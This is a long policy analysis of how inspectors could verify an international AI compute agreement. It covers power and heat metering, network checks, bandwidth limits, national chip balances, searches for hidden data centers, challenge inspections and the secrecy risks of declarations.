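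How a site's power use changes over time can hint at the type of work it is doing. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a steady load, with thousands of chips running near their rated power for days or months, and inference as a load that varies with customers' requests. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) summarizes earlier measurements that show separate phases within inference, one when the chips process the prompt and another when they generate the answer. A site that draws a constant 88 MW for two months is probably training, although it could be generating synthetic text around the clock.

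Training has a more distinctive pattern on a scale of seconds. In every step, the chips calculate, then exchange results and wait for each other. Because they pause together, the whole site's power draw drops. Meta wrote in its 2024 report on the Llama 3 models that such pauses could instantly change a data center's load by tens of megawatts.

Companies treat detailed measurements of whole facilities as proprietary, so outsiders have to work with models. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a data center using Ko and Zhu's model, which is based on published measurements. In that model, the cycle repeats about once a second, and power drops by about 30% while the chips exchange results. Site A's chips alone draw about 35 MW, so a 30% drop would be around 10 MW. On a single A100, the cycle changed the power by only about 0.4%, because one chip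 has no others to wait for.

The researchers wrote software that follows this cycle even when the cycle speeds up or slows down. The software detected at least 96% of simulated training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A utility's billing meter, which typically averages over 15 or 30 minutes, would miss the cycle.

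A false-alarm rate of 1% is high for continuous monitoring. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested combining the evidence from a whole day, which produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

### Telling training from inference on a single chip

Two other teams measured real chips in 2026. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of the counters that Nvidia builds into its chips, which report power, temperature, clock speed and memory use, among other things. They took readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, which is newer than the H100. Their classifier correctly identified whether a chip was training a model 98.2% of the time.

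Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, the H100's successor. They took 930 five-second recordings at 10 million samples a second, covering 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in current at the end of each step, when the chip updates the weights. The current dips because memory speed limits the chip during the update.

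An operator who controls the software can replace the counter readings with a recording of harmless work, but can't replace the readings from a probe that belongs to the inspectors.

Even an accurate classifier can raise many false alarms at a large site. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that were not training. If inspectors applied it to the 10,000 chips in Site A's hall 5 and none of them was training, it would flag about 300.

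### When the operator wants to mislead

Accuracy figures like 97% or 98% are averages over workloads that the researchers chose. An operator hiding a training run would choose the workload the classifier handles worst. It could also build a copy of the classifier and test disguises on its own chips until one worked. Accuracy on the hardest case is therefore better evidence than the average, but it only covers disguises that someone has already tried.

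Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise, such as imitating cryptocurrency mining or mixing training with inference, and tested each on a classifier that had not been trained on it. Detection fell below 90% for five families and to 43% for the hardest, which hides brief updates to a small part of a model in a stream of ordinary inference. Gargiulo and Kulp tested a similar disguise on a classifier trained only on recordings of undisguised workloads. It detected between 30% and 74% of cases, depending on the language model. Training it on other disguises raised this to between 48% and 88%, and adding a rule to check for the dip in current during weight updates raised it to at least 98%. But the researchers wrote that rule for a disguise they already knew, and an operator could design another to evade it.

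However, the four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28 to 69%. That would lengthen Site A's 58-day run to between 81 and 189 days, which would give inspectors more time to notice it.

The simulated data center gave a similar result. Of eight disguises, only large variations in the amount of work per step did much to hide training from the tracking software. The strongest form of this disguise hid 73% of the five-minute periods, but a full day of data still exposed 87% of the runs. In a small experiment on a real chip, the developer needed 93% more computing to train an equally good model this way. Kimpson and colleagues point out that large batteries between the chips and the meter could also smooth out the cycle without slowing the training. Inspectors could respond by placing the meter between the chips and the batteries. They would also have to investigate legitimate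 loads with a similar rhythm, such as servers that process prompts in regular batches.

Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 that classifying work by its power draw would be difficult against a state. They thought it might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the operator's code, because the inspectors could then record what the permitted work looks like on the operator's own chips. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this idea on one H200 with a small, 168-million-parameter language model. He trained his software only on recordings of permitted work (processing prompts, generating text and sitting idle), and it then flagged anything else.

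The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including five kinds of disguised training, although it had been given no examples of training, disguised or not. It also detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson inserted between periods of declared inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

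The weak point is the recording of permitted work. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed the best-disguised training completely. It also raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so inspectors would not have noticed the problem. They would need to supervise the recording closely and later run training themselves to test whether the monitor still worked. That test has to use training that looks almost like permitted work, because the corrupted monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training.

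Inspectors would also need a recording of every permitted workload. When Kimpson left prompt processing out of the recordings, the software flagged all of it. So the method is a reasonable fit for a data center that runs one declared service, but a poor one for hall 5, where customers may change every week.

### Heat as a second meter

Cooling gives inspectors a measurement that doesn't depend on the electrical supply. The water that cools Site A's halls has to carry away nearly all of the 70 MW that the computing equipment draws. The amount of heat it removes is

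heat = water flow × 4.2 kilojoules per liter per °C × temperature rise.

If the water warms by 10 °C on its way through the halls, about 1,700 liters must flow through every second. Inspectors could clamp a flow meter to the outside of the pipe and put thermometers where the water enters and leaves the halls. If each thermometer could be wrong by 0.1 °C, the resulting error would be up to 2%, about the same as for the electricity meter above.

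The main benefit of measuring heat is that it also reveals electricity that bypasses the meters. Suppose the operator ran 2,850 hidden chips from a hidden 5 MW generator. The substation's meter would show nothing unusual, but the halls would give off about 4 MW more heat. At the same flow, the water would warm by 10.6 °C instead of 10 °C. To hide this, the operator would need separate cooling for those chips.

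An infrared camera outside the fence or on a satellite can show which cooling units are warm. If the operator reports that two halls are idle but their cooling units are as hot as the rest, inspectors have a reason to visit. The images show only roughly how much heat the units give off, especially when the weather changes.

Heat measurements show very little about the type of work, because water and pipes warm and cool slowly, which smooths out the one-second cycle of training. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that combining thermal sensors with power meters could narrow their bound on hidden work, but leave this for future research.

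### Comparing the network with the declaration

Inspectors can't tell from power and heat readings whether Site A's chips form one cluster or several, so they also have to check how the chips are connected. Links between the chips get much slower with distance.

| Link | Speed at Site A | What inspectors compare with the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Between the eight chips in a server | About 3,600 Gbit/s per chip in each direction | The server model and its circuit boards |
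| Between servers and racks | 400 Gbit/s per chip | Network ports, switches and the cable map |
| Out of the building | 400 Gbit/s for the whole site | Fibers in the entry ducts, the equipment at both ends, and the telecom company's records |

The links inside a server are built into its boards, so inspectors can check them when they open servers for the chip count. The links between servers pass through switches, which forward data from one cable to another. In a common design with three layers of 64-port switches, a cluster needs about 5 switches for every 64 chips. Halls 1 to 4 would therefore have about 3,125 switches and hall 5 about 780.

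An inventory of switches would reveal a large hidden cluster, but not a connection between two declared ones. Joining all five halls into one cluster of 50,000 chips would take about 3,900 switches, the same total as keeping them separate, and only the cables would be different.

Joint training wouldn't take many cables. A bundle of 100 links between hall 5 and the others, at 400 Gbit/s each, could move a terabyte in 0.2 seconds, which is fast enough. If inspectors checked a random sample of Site A's tens of thousands of cables, they would probably miss that bundle. They should instead trace every cable that crosses the wall of hall 5. The number of ducts is limited, and inspectors who visited during construction will know where they are.

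Switches can also list the devices connected to each of their ports, which inspectors can compare with the cable map. The operator controls the software that produces the list, so inspectors should confirm part of it by hand. Inspectors can also send test data from a server in hall 1. If it arrives in hall 5, the two halls are connected, even if the declaration doesn't show a link. If it doesn't arrive, the halls may still be connected, because the operator could have switched off a port for the day. Seals on unused ports would make it harder to switch the connection back on after the visit.

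The links out of the building need a different check because inspectors can learn little about their speed by counting fibers. With the right equipment at each end, one pair of fibers can carry more than 10,000 Gbit/s, or 25 times the total declared for Site A's two routes. Inspectors have to identify the equipment at both ends, but the far end may be in a building they have no right to enter. The telecom company's records would help if the operator leases the line, but some operators own their fibers.

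### Limiting bandwidth by design

An agreement could also require a network that is too slow for large training runs, which Scher and Thiergart consider especially promising. They suggest, for example, groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. Each group could answer customers' questions efficiently, but the groups could not efficiently train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code.

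The idea works because training moves far more data than inference. When several groups train one model, each calculates its own adjustments to the weights, called gradients, and the groups must combine them. For a model with 500 billion parameters, in 16-bit format:

- 500 billion × 2 bytes = 1 TB of gradients
- 1 TB = 8,000 gigabits
- 8,000 gigabits ÷ 100 Gbit/s = 80 seconds

If Site A's run processed 16 million tokens per step, a step would take about 2.4 seconds. An 80-second exchange after every step would make the run more than 30 times slower.

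Sending text takes far less bandwidth than exchanging gradients. If a group of 128 chips generates 100,000 tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each, it needs only 3.2 Mbit/s to send them out. An agreement could therefore set the limit at 100 Mbit/s, about 30 times what the text needs. At that speed, one exchange of gradients would take 22 hours.

The operator would declare the size of each group, the permitted speed and the device that enforces it. Inspectors could check that each group has a single slow port to the outside and that seals cover its other ports. Software can't make a slow port faster, so the operator would have to install new hardware to break the rule. A bandwidth limit is therefore one of the few design features that restrict how a data center can be used, as pipes and tanks do in a reprocessing plant.

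It would also cause practical problems. Loading a new 500-billion-parameter model into a group would take 22 hours too, so operators would want an exception, perhaps with an inspector present. Services that generate video would need a higher limit. Each group could still train on its own, and at 40% utilization, 128 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 230 days. At Site A, the bandwidth limit could apply only to hall 5, because it would be useless in halls 1 to 4 as long as the developer has permission to train there.

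### Training across distant sites

Researchers have been finding ways to train models with much less communication. Each site can train separately for many steps before combining its results with the others, and developers can compress what the sites send. If the sites in the example exchanged results only once every 500 steps, they would do so about every 20 minutes. An 80-second transfer at 100 Gbit/s would then add only about 7% to the training time, so that speed would no longer be a barrier. At 100 Mbit/s the transfer would still take 22 hours, but better compression would shorten it. Training this way may produce a somewhat worse model for the same amount of computation.

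The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the MIRI draft's rule on which chips count together. The draft joins servers into one cluster if their connection is faster than 25 Gbit/s. At that speed, the transfer takes 320 seconds and would lengthen the run by about 27%, which a determined developer might accept. The draft also counts chips together if their network lets them work on one job, which partly covers this case, but inspectors would find that condition harder to check than a speed.

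Companies have already trained models across several sites. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, in multiple data centers connected by its own fast network. Public runs over ordinary internet connections have been far smaller. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. The run used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 6% of the MIRI draft's upper limit.

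For Scher and Thiergart, progress of this kind is a reason to track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centers.

### Network taps and analog sensors

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Baker and colleagues propose attaching taps to the links between AI chips, using devices that both sides have examined, and comparing the traffic with the declared work. According to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, the traffic could show that the operator runs only approved models, uses them only for permitted purposes and is not training anything in secret, even within a single rack. It could also show that safety tests used the real model instead of a substitute.

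If all 40,000 links in halls 1 to 4 ran at full speed, they would carry 2 million gigabytes of data every second. Rather than store all of it, the taps could keep only hashes or random samples, which a verifier could later compare with a re-run of the declared work. The outside witness in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' training proofs would depend on similar recordings.

Taps also fail if data can go around them. MIRI warns that an operator might smuggle data out of a cluster even if inspectors had tapped every optical fiber. Power cables, for example, can also carry signals.

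Scher and Thiergart describe a design that does more than a tap. A secure processor sits beside an AI chip, saves snapshots of the chip's memory and controls which other chips the AI chip can exchange data with. An enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

Analog sensors, such as power meters and current probes, measure physical effects of computing without reading any data. Baker and colleagues would combine them with re-runs, which would show whether the declared jobs are real. The sensors would then show whether those jobs account for all the computing. To check this with sensors, inspectors would need to predict how efficiently a given job can run on a given cluster and how much power it should draw.

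In 2025 Baker and colleagues listed much of this technology as unfinished. Engineers still had to find or design suitable taps and sensors and develop tamper-proof enclosures for the servers. Nobody had a method for proving from a cluster's traffic that it had run only the declared job. Both approaches would also need the kind of trusted computing facility that re-runs require.

By late 2026 researchers had tested analog sensors only on a small scale. Kimpson, like Gargiulo and Kulp, used a single H200 at Amodo Design, a company that provides chips fitted with measuring instruments. Kimpson did not test whether one probe could monitor several chips at once. At the sampling rate Gargiulo and Kulp used, a probe on every chip at Site A would produce about a terabyte of data a second. They found that their classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 as many samples, which would cut the data to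 about 4 gigabytes a second. An external meter on a group of chips would be much cheaper, but in October 2026 Kimpson and colleagues were still planning to try one on a real training run and did not yet have the hardware.

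## Finding what was not declared

Suppose Site A passes every check, from its serial numbers to its power meters, but the same company runs an unreported data center 200 kilometers away. A rival might wrongly take Site A's results as evidence that the whole country is complying.

### Iraq's hidden program

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's declaration to the IAEA was far from complete, even though its fuel records were essentially correct. Inspectors visited the research center at Tuwaitha about twice a year to check the reactor fuel, and found none missing. After Iraq lost the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors access to the whole country, and they discovered a large secret program to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, close to the buildings inspectors had been visiting.

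In response, the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that adopts it declares its nuclear material and much of what it would need to make more. The AI counterparts in this table are illustrative.

| Declared under the Additional Protocol | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Fuel-cycle research, even without nuclear material | Research on training methods and chip design |
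| Every building on a nuclear site | Every building on a data center campus |
| Uranium mines and mills | Chip and memory factories |
| Factories that make parts such as centrifuge rotors | Makers of servers, network switches and large cooling units |
| Exports of specialized equipment | Exports of AI chips and chipmaking machines |
| Plans for the next ten years | Planned data centers and factories |

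The wider declarations give analysts more to compare. If a state declares a factory for centrifuge parts but no enrichment plant, analysts can ask where the parts went.

The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access". They can visit any place on a nuclear site, as well as mines, factories and other declared locations, to check that the declaration is complete or to resolve a contradiction. Elsewhere in the country, they may only ask to take environmental samples, and a state that cannot allow this must try to satisfy them in another way.

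### The broader conclusion

If a state has an Additional Protocol, the IAEA can eventually draw the "broader conclusion" that *all* of the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. According to Japan's nuclear research agency, JAEA, this conclusion rests on two findings: no sign that anyone diverted declared material, and no sign of undeclared material or activities. Without the second finding, the IAEA can draw a conclusion only about the material the state declared.

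For 2025, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had the protocol, according to a June statement by the EU (2026). Another 44 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements but no protocol, based on the totals in Elbalad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*. The IAEA therefore gave its strongest assurance for about 41% of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements.

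Reaching the conclusion can take a long time. The United Arab Emirates has had a protocol in force since 2010, but 2025 was only the fourth year for which it received the conclusion (Rasheed, 2026, *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*). A state can also lose the conclusion. The EU noted that the IAEA again could not draw it for Ukraine because the war kept inspectors from some declared material, although they had found nothing suspicious. States have a practical reason to want the conclusion, since it allows the IAEA to reduce routine inspections. In 2024, 71 of the 75 states with the conclusion had such an arrangement, according to JAEA.

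The absence of any sign of undeclared activity is reassuring only if someone has looked for it. In 2025 the IAEA collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

Dust and soil samples are especially useful because uranium particles can stay in them for decades. In May 2025 the IAEA reported that Iran had still not credibly explained nuclear material at three undeclared locations, which it linked to a secret program that ran until the early 2000s. An AI cluster leaves no comparable trace. If a state removed the chips from a hidden data center, inspectors might find heavy cables and cooling pipes, but these would not show what the chips had computed.

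### A chip balance for one country

Inspectors could look for undeclared AI chips by applying the IAEA's stocktaking equation to a whole country:

remainder = older stock + production + imports − exports − scrap − declared stock.

The table is a worked example for a hypothetical Country X, which makes some of its own chips. The records start in 2023, so "older stock" means chips already in the country by then. All figures are in H100-equivalents, and the last column gives the standard error, a measure of how far off each figure typically is.

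| Entry | Amount | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Older stock | +300,000 | 60,000 |
| Production | +1,000,000 | 80,000 |
| Imports | +2,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Exports | −200,000 | 10,000 |
| Scrap | −100,000 | 20,000 |
| Declared stock | −2,900,000 | 10,000 |
| **Remainder** | **100,000** | **about 105,000** |

If the errors are independent, the error of the remainder is the square root of the sum of their squares. In thousands:

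√(60² + 80² + 20² + 10² + 20² + 10²) ≈ 105.

The remainder of 100,000 could therefore be an accounting error or a hidden cluster twice the size of Site A.

If inspectors accept a false alarm for one honest country in 20, they should raise the alarm only when the remainder exceeds 1.645 × 105,000, or about 173,000. A hidden stock would have to be twice that size, or about 345,000 H100-equivalents, to have a 95% chance of pushing the remainder above that threshold. At 40% utilization, that many chips could perform the 10^26 FLOP run planned at Site A in eight or nine days.

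The largest error in the table comes from production. A chip factory knows how many silicon wafers it processes, but only some of the chips on each wafer work, and companies keep that share secret. If a factory declared that 60% of its chips worked when the true figure was 65%, it would have 8% more chips than it reported. Inspectors at the factory could count the finished chips instead of relying on the declared share. With almost perfect figures for production and imports, the smallest stock they could reliably detect in Country X would fall to about 213,000 chips.

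Most of the remaining error comes from older chips. The IAEA had a similar task when South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and its inspectors reconstructed years of past uranium enrichment from the plant's operating records. For chips, inspectors could use old invoices and customs records, though some buyers will have closed or resold their hardware. This error should shrink as old chips break or become too slow to matter.

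### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips don't appear in any of the importing country's records, so if smugglers brought 500,000 chips into Country X and the government hid them all, the remainder would still be 100,000.

The smuggling of Nvidia chips into China shows how large this gap can be. According to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*, Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Her 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, a range several times larger than the smallest stock detectable in Country X. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 alone. That figure counts chips of any speed rather than H100-equivalents, so the two estimates may be consistent.

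The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a higher estimate of over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. SemiAnalysis doesn't explain how it converted chips into power. If the figure includes the rest of the servers and the network, as at Site A, it corresponds to about 1.1 million H100s. If it covers only the chips and they are all B200s, it corresponds to 1.5 million of them, or nearly 3.8 million H100-equivalents.

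Comparing two countries' trade records can reveal some chip smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 100,000 chips. But this comparison worked because the chips broke American rules and Chinese customs still recorded the servers. A government that wanted to hide chips from a treaty body would probably not publish those records.

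A worldwide balance of chips is harder to evade, because every smuggled chip left a factory somewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced worldwide to the companies that owned them. They expect that further work could trace much of the other 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for. This gives a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster, but the bound is still 20 times the size of Site A.

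A national balance also misses chips that a country rents remotely, because they belong in the balance of the country that holds them. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing.

### Track chips or look for data centers?

Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips, by locating each one once and then keeping it under watch. Besides the progress in training across distant sites, they give three reasons:

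- Secret data centers may be hard to detect.
- Chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate, which is AI work rather than buildings.
- Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors would have few factories to watch.

The last reason is probably the strongest. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today. They argue that if every new chip went to a monitored facility, inspectors would only have to search for chips that existed when the agreement began.

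Epoch AI's results also suggest that chips are easier to trace than data centers. Epoch identified the owners of 78% of the world's advanced AI chips, but the data centers in its catalog held only 15%. The comparison is not entirely fair, since Epoch looked only for large sites.

One reason to search for data centers directly is that some chips have already disappeared. A tracking system introduced in 2027 would not cover chips smuggled in 2024, but those chips still need power and cooling, which could help inspectors find them. Inspectors would also need to search because a chip balance could show that 300,000 chips were missing from Country X, but not where they were.

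The United States would also have to rely on China's cooperation to count the chips that Huawei orders from Chinese factories, whereas its satellites can photograph a building without permission. Koopmanschap and Barten do not consider how the two governments would check each other's enforcement. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop independent ways to monitor AI computing.

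Baker and colleagues also point out that data centers contain many specialized components besides chips, so documents from the suppliers of those components could reveal a hidden site. A state might get its chips from smugglers but order its transformers and cooling units from ordinary manufacturers.

Most researchers want to both track chips and search for undeclared sites. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a register of chip locations and six include satellite surveillance. Scher and Thiergart would also monitor data centers, but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable. This seems right for new chips, while searching for sites is more useful for finding older and smuggled ones.

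### How small a data center can intelligence services find?

Scher and colleagues think a site with 10,000 chips is probably fairly easy to find. They expect intelligence agencies and police to combine supply-chain records, power data, open sources and informants. The best public evidence for the 10,000-chip figure covers only detection from satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten also put the lower limit for detection at around 10,000 chips, or about 10 megawatts, partly because the cooling equipment looks different below that size.

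| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual on such a small building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; everything fits in a 12-meter container | 10 months |

A cluster at the limit of detection could exceed the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban within three days, and even one housed in a shipping container could do so within a year. These times assume 40% utilization in 16-bit format.

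A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of cooling towers beside a building that small stands out.

The direct evidence is more limited and comes from one project in 2025, in which Joshua Clymer built a classifier to recognize data centers. The classifier found every test site above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. No test site was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the smallest size it can detect could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

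Power records are less useful for finding smaller sites. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. Investigators could check each one, along with the cryptocurrency mines and factories that also draw steady power. But a 0.1-megawatt load looks like that of any of millions of mid-sized businesses.

The 10-megawatt limit also covers more computing each year. With Nvidia's GB200 racks, 10 megawatts of equipment amounts to over 14,000 H100-equivalents.

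All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. A state could put the chips inside a steelworks that already has cooling towers, or on a military base. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal a data center hidden on the seabed, and notes that nobody had seriously investigated this before.

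A state could also divide a training run among many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that several detection methods together make such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret. This conclusion is more optimistic than Scher and Thiergart's view, and it probably depends on how many of the chips inspectors have already tracked.

### The chance of catching a covert project

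Koopmanschap and Barten rate each detection method by the size of the site but do not estimate the overall probability of detection. They say it is hard to judge from public information what intelligence agencies could achieve by combining methods.

The arithmetic of combining methods is simple. If each of four independent methods has a 45% chance of exposing a project, the chance that at least one succeeds is

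1 − 0.55^4 ≈ 91%,

which just exceeds the 90% confidence that Baker and colleagues suggest might be enough. These probabilities are hypothetical, and the calculation is fragile. A smaller project uses less power, needs fewer chips and employs fewer people, so it is harder to detect by every method at once. If a state chose a project small enough to reduce each chance to 15%, the total would fall to 48%.

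The number of employees matters for the same reason. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a one-in-1,000 chance of revealing it in a given year. With 500 people, the chance that somebody does so within three years is about 78%, but with 50 it is only 14%. A government could lower these chances by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families. Using AI for most of the research could also make the secret easier to keep, because the project would need fewer people.

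### Inspections on demand

If intelligence points to a hidden site, inspectors need a way to get in. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member state. The organization's Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The inspected state must let the team inside within 108 hours of its arrival in the country. Once the team reaches the site, it can watch the exits until it is let in.

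A delay of 108 hours would matter at a data center, because a crew could remove 1,250 servers, enough to hold 10,000 H100s, in much less time. But the crew would have trouble getting the servers past inspectors at the gate, and couldn't easily remove the substation and cooling pipes. An AI agreement should probably require access within a day and require the state to explain any empty hall with several megawatts of cooling.

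States that have a legal right to request an inspection won't necessarily use it. No state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years. One reason may be that a state that accuses another and finds nothing loses credibility and may have revealed how its intelligence services work.

The IAEA has a similar power, the special inspection, and invoked it in North Korea. In 1992 its analysis of samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The next year the IAEA asked to visit two suspected waste sites, which American satellites had photographed. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA never got to see the sites, but other governments learned from the dispute that the declaration was probably incomplete.

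### Whistleblowers and interviews

People can reveal things that satellites and customs records can't, such as the purpose of a building. In 1991 a defector told American officials about Iraq's secret enrichment program. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz. Western intelligence agencies, by contrast, uncovered the plant at Fordow.

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claims about AI, including claims about chip production. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking limits on research. Those aimed at covert projects include whistleblower programs, interviews and international search warrants.

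Informants can take great risks. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear center, described its weapons work to a British newspaper. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. An AI agreement could offer informants asylum and money, but it would also have to cover their families. The UN Security Council took a similar step in 2002, when it allowed inspectors in Iraq to take scientists and their relatives abroad for interviews.

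Informants can also be wrong, or lie. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball falsely told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons, and the United States used his story to justify invading Iraq in 2003. In an AI agreement, inspectors should treat a tip as a reason to check the power records and visit the site rather than as proof, since a rival could plant a false story to get its inspectors into a competitor's data center.

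Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages in December 2002, and the United States called it incomplete. After the invasion, American search teams found no stockpiles of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Iraq had been unable to prove that it had no hidden weapons, partly because it had secretly destroyed many of its old ones and kept poor records. Country X could be in the same position if it had scrapped 100,000 old chips without witnesses. An AI agreement would have to state in advance how many unaccounted-for chips the parties will accept, and which records a state must keep when it destroys a chip.

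## Protecting the secrets in a declaration

Harack and colleagues recount that Saddam Hussein feared foreign powers would use what UN inspectors learned about his security forces to attack his regime. This gave Iraq a reason to obstruct inspectors even if it had no weapons to hide. His fear had some basis, since American officials admitted in January 1999 that US spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. A state that opened its AI data centers to a rival would run a similar risk, even if it obeyed every rule.

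### What a rival could gain from each entry

Site A's declarations would be useful to a hostile reader in several ways.

| What the owner declares | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|
| Coordinates and site plan | Aim missiles or drones, or place agents nearby |
| Power feeds and cooling | Pick out the few transformers or pumps whose loss would stop the site |
| Network layout | Choose which known flaws to try against the switches, and find the machines that store checkpoints |
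| Tenants and responsible managers | Decide whom to bribe, blackmail or trick |
| Compute plan | Estimate how capable the next model will be and when it will be ready |
| Training code and data | Copy methods that took years to develop |
| Checkpoints | Use the model without training one |

The checkpoints are probably the most valuable secrets. In 16-bit format, the finished weights of Site A's 500-billion-parameter model take up 1 terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the 58-day run that produces them costs about $174 million, not counting earlier experiments.

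The compute plan loses its value quickly, because anyone can test the model once the developer releases it, while the data center's coordinates stay useful for as long as the building stands. Together, the plan and the coordinates would show a rival which site to attack and by what date.

Inspectors can do some of their work with less information. To check Site A's power balance, they need the capacity of its grid connection and the meter readings, but the rival government doesn't need a diagram of which transformer feeds which hall. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods similarly recommends some checks that don't expose code, weights or training data.

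### The register as a target list

The dilemma is sharpest under a deterrence arrangement such as MAIM, in which rivals would spare certified projects and threaten the rest. They can't spare a project without knowing where it is. But a state that discloses its projects' locations has to trust its rivals to keep their promise after a crisis or a change of government, because they could use the same information to attack.

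Some exposure might still make war less likely. A threat to disable a forbidden project is credible only if the project can be reached, so a state that could hide or bury all its data centers would have less to fear from breaking the rules. Harack and colleagues sketch a version of this argument for two states that believe power shifts mainly through developing AI rather than using it. The two could agree to do all major development in large data centers at known locations and run finished models in small, hidden ones. A state that left the agreement would put its development at risk, but not the AI its armed forces relied on. Neither side would gain much from striking first, because some of the other's hidden data centers would probably survive.

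The hidden data centers would be shipping containers. Engineers from both states would examine the chips inside and install sensors to detect tampering, and the owner could then move the container anywhere. The other state would monitor the chips through a data link, which the owner would route to hide the container's location. If the link failed for longer than an agreed time, the owner would have to bring the container back for inspection.

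Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative. A rival could, for example, set off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and work out a container's location from the time at which its sensors registered the event. The owner also couldn't replace broken chips without another joint inspection. The plan assumes that running models can't shift the balance of power much, although reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data depend on running models at large scale.

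The argument against exposing secrets is that states will then refuse to declare. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because access that shows compliance can also reveal weaknesses for an enemy to exploit in a later war. Iran's experience in 2025 would add to a government's doubts about an AI register.

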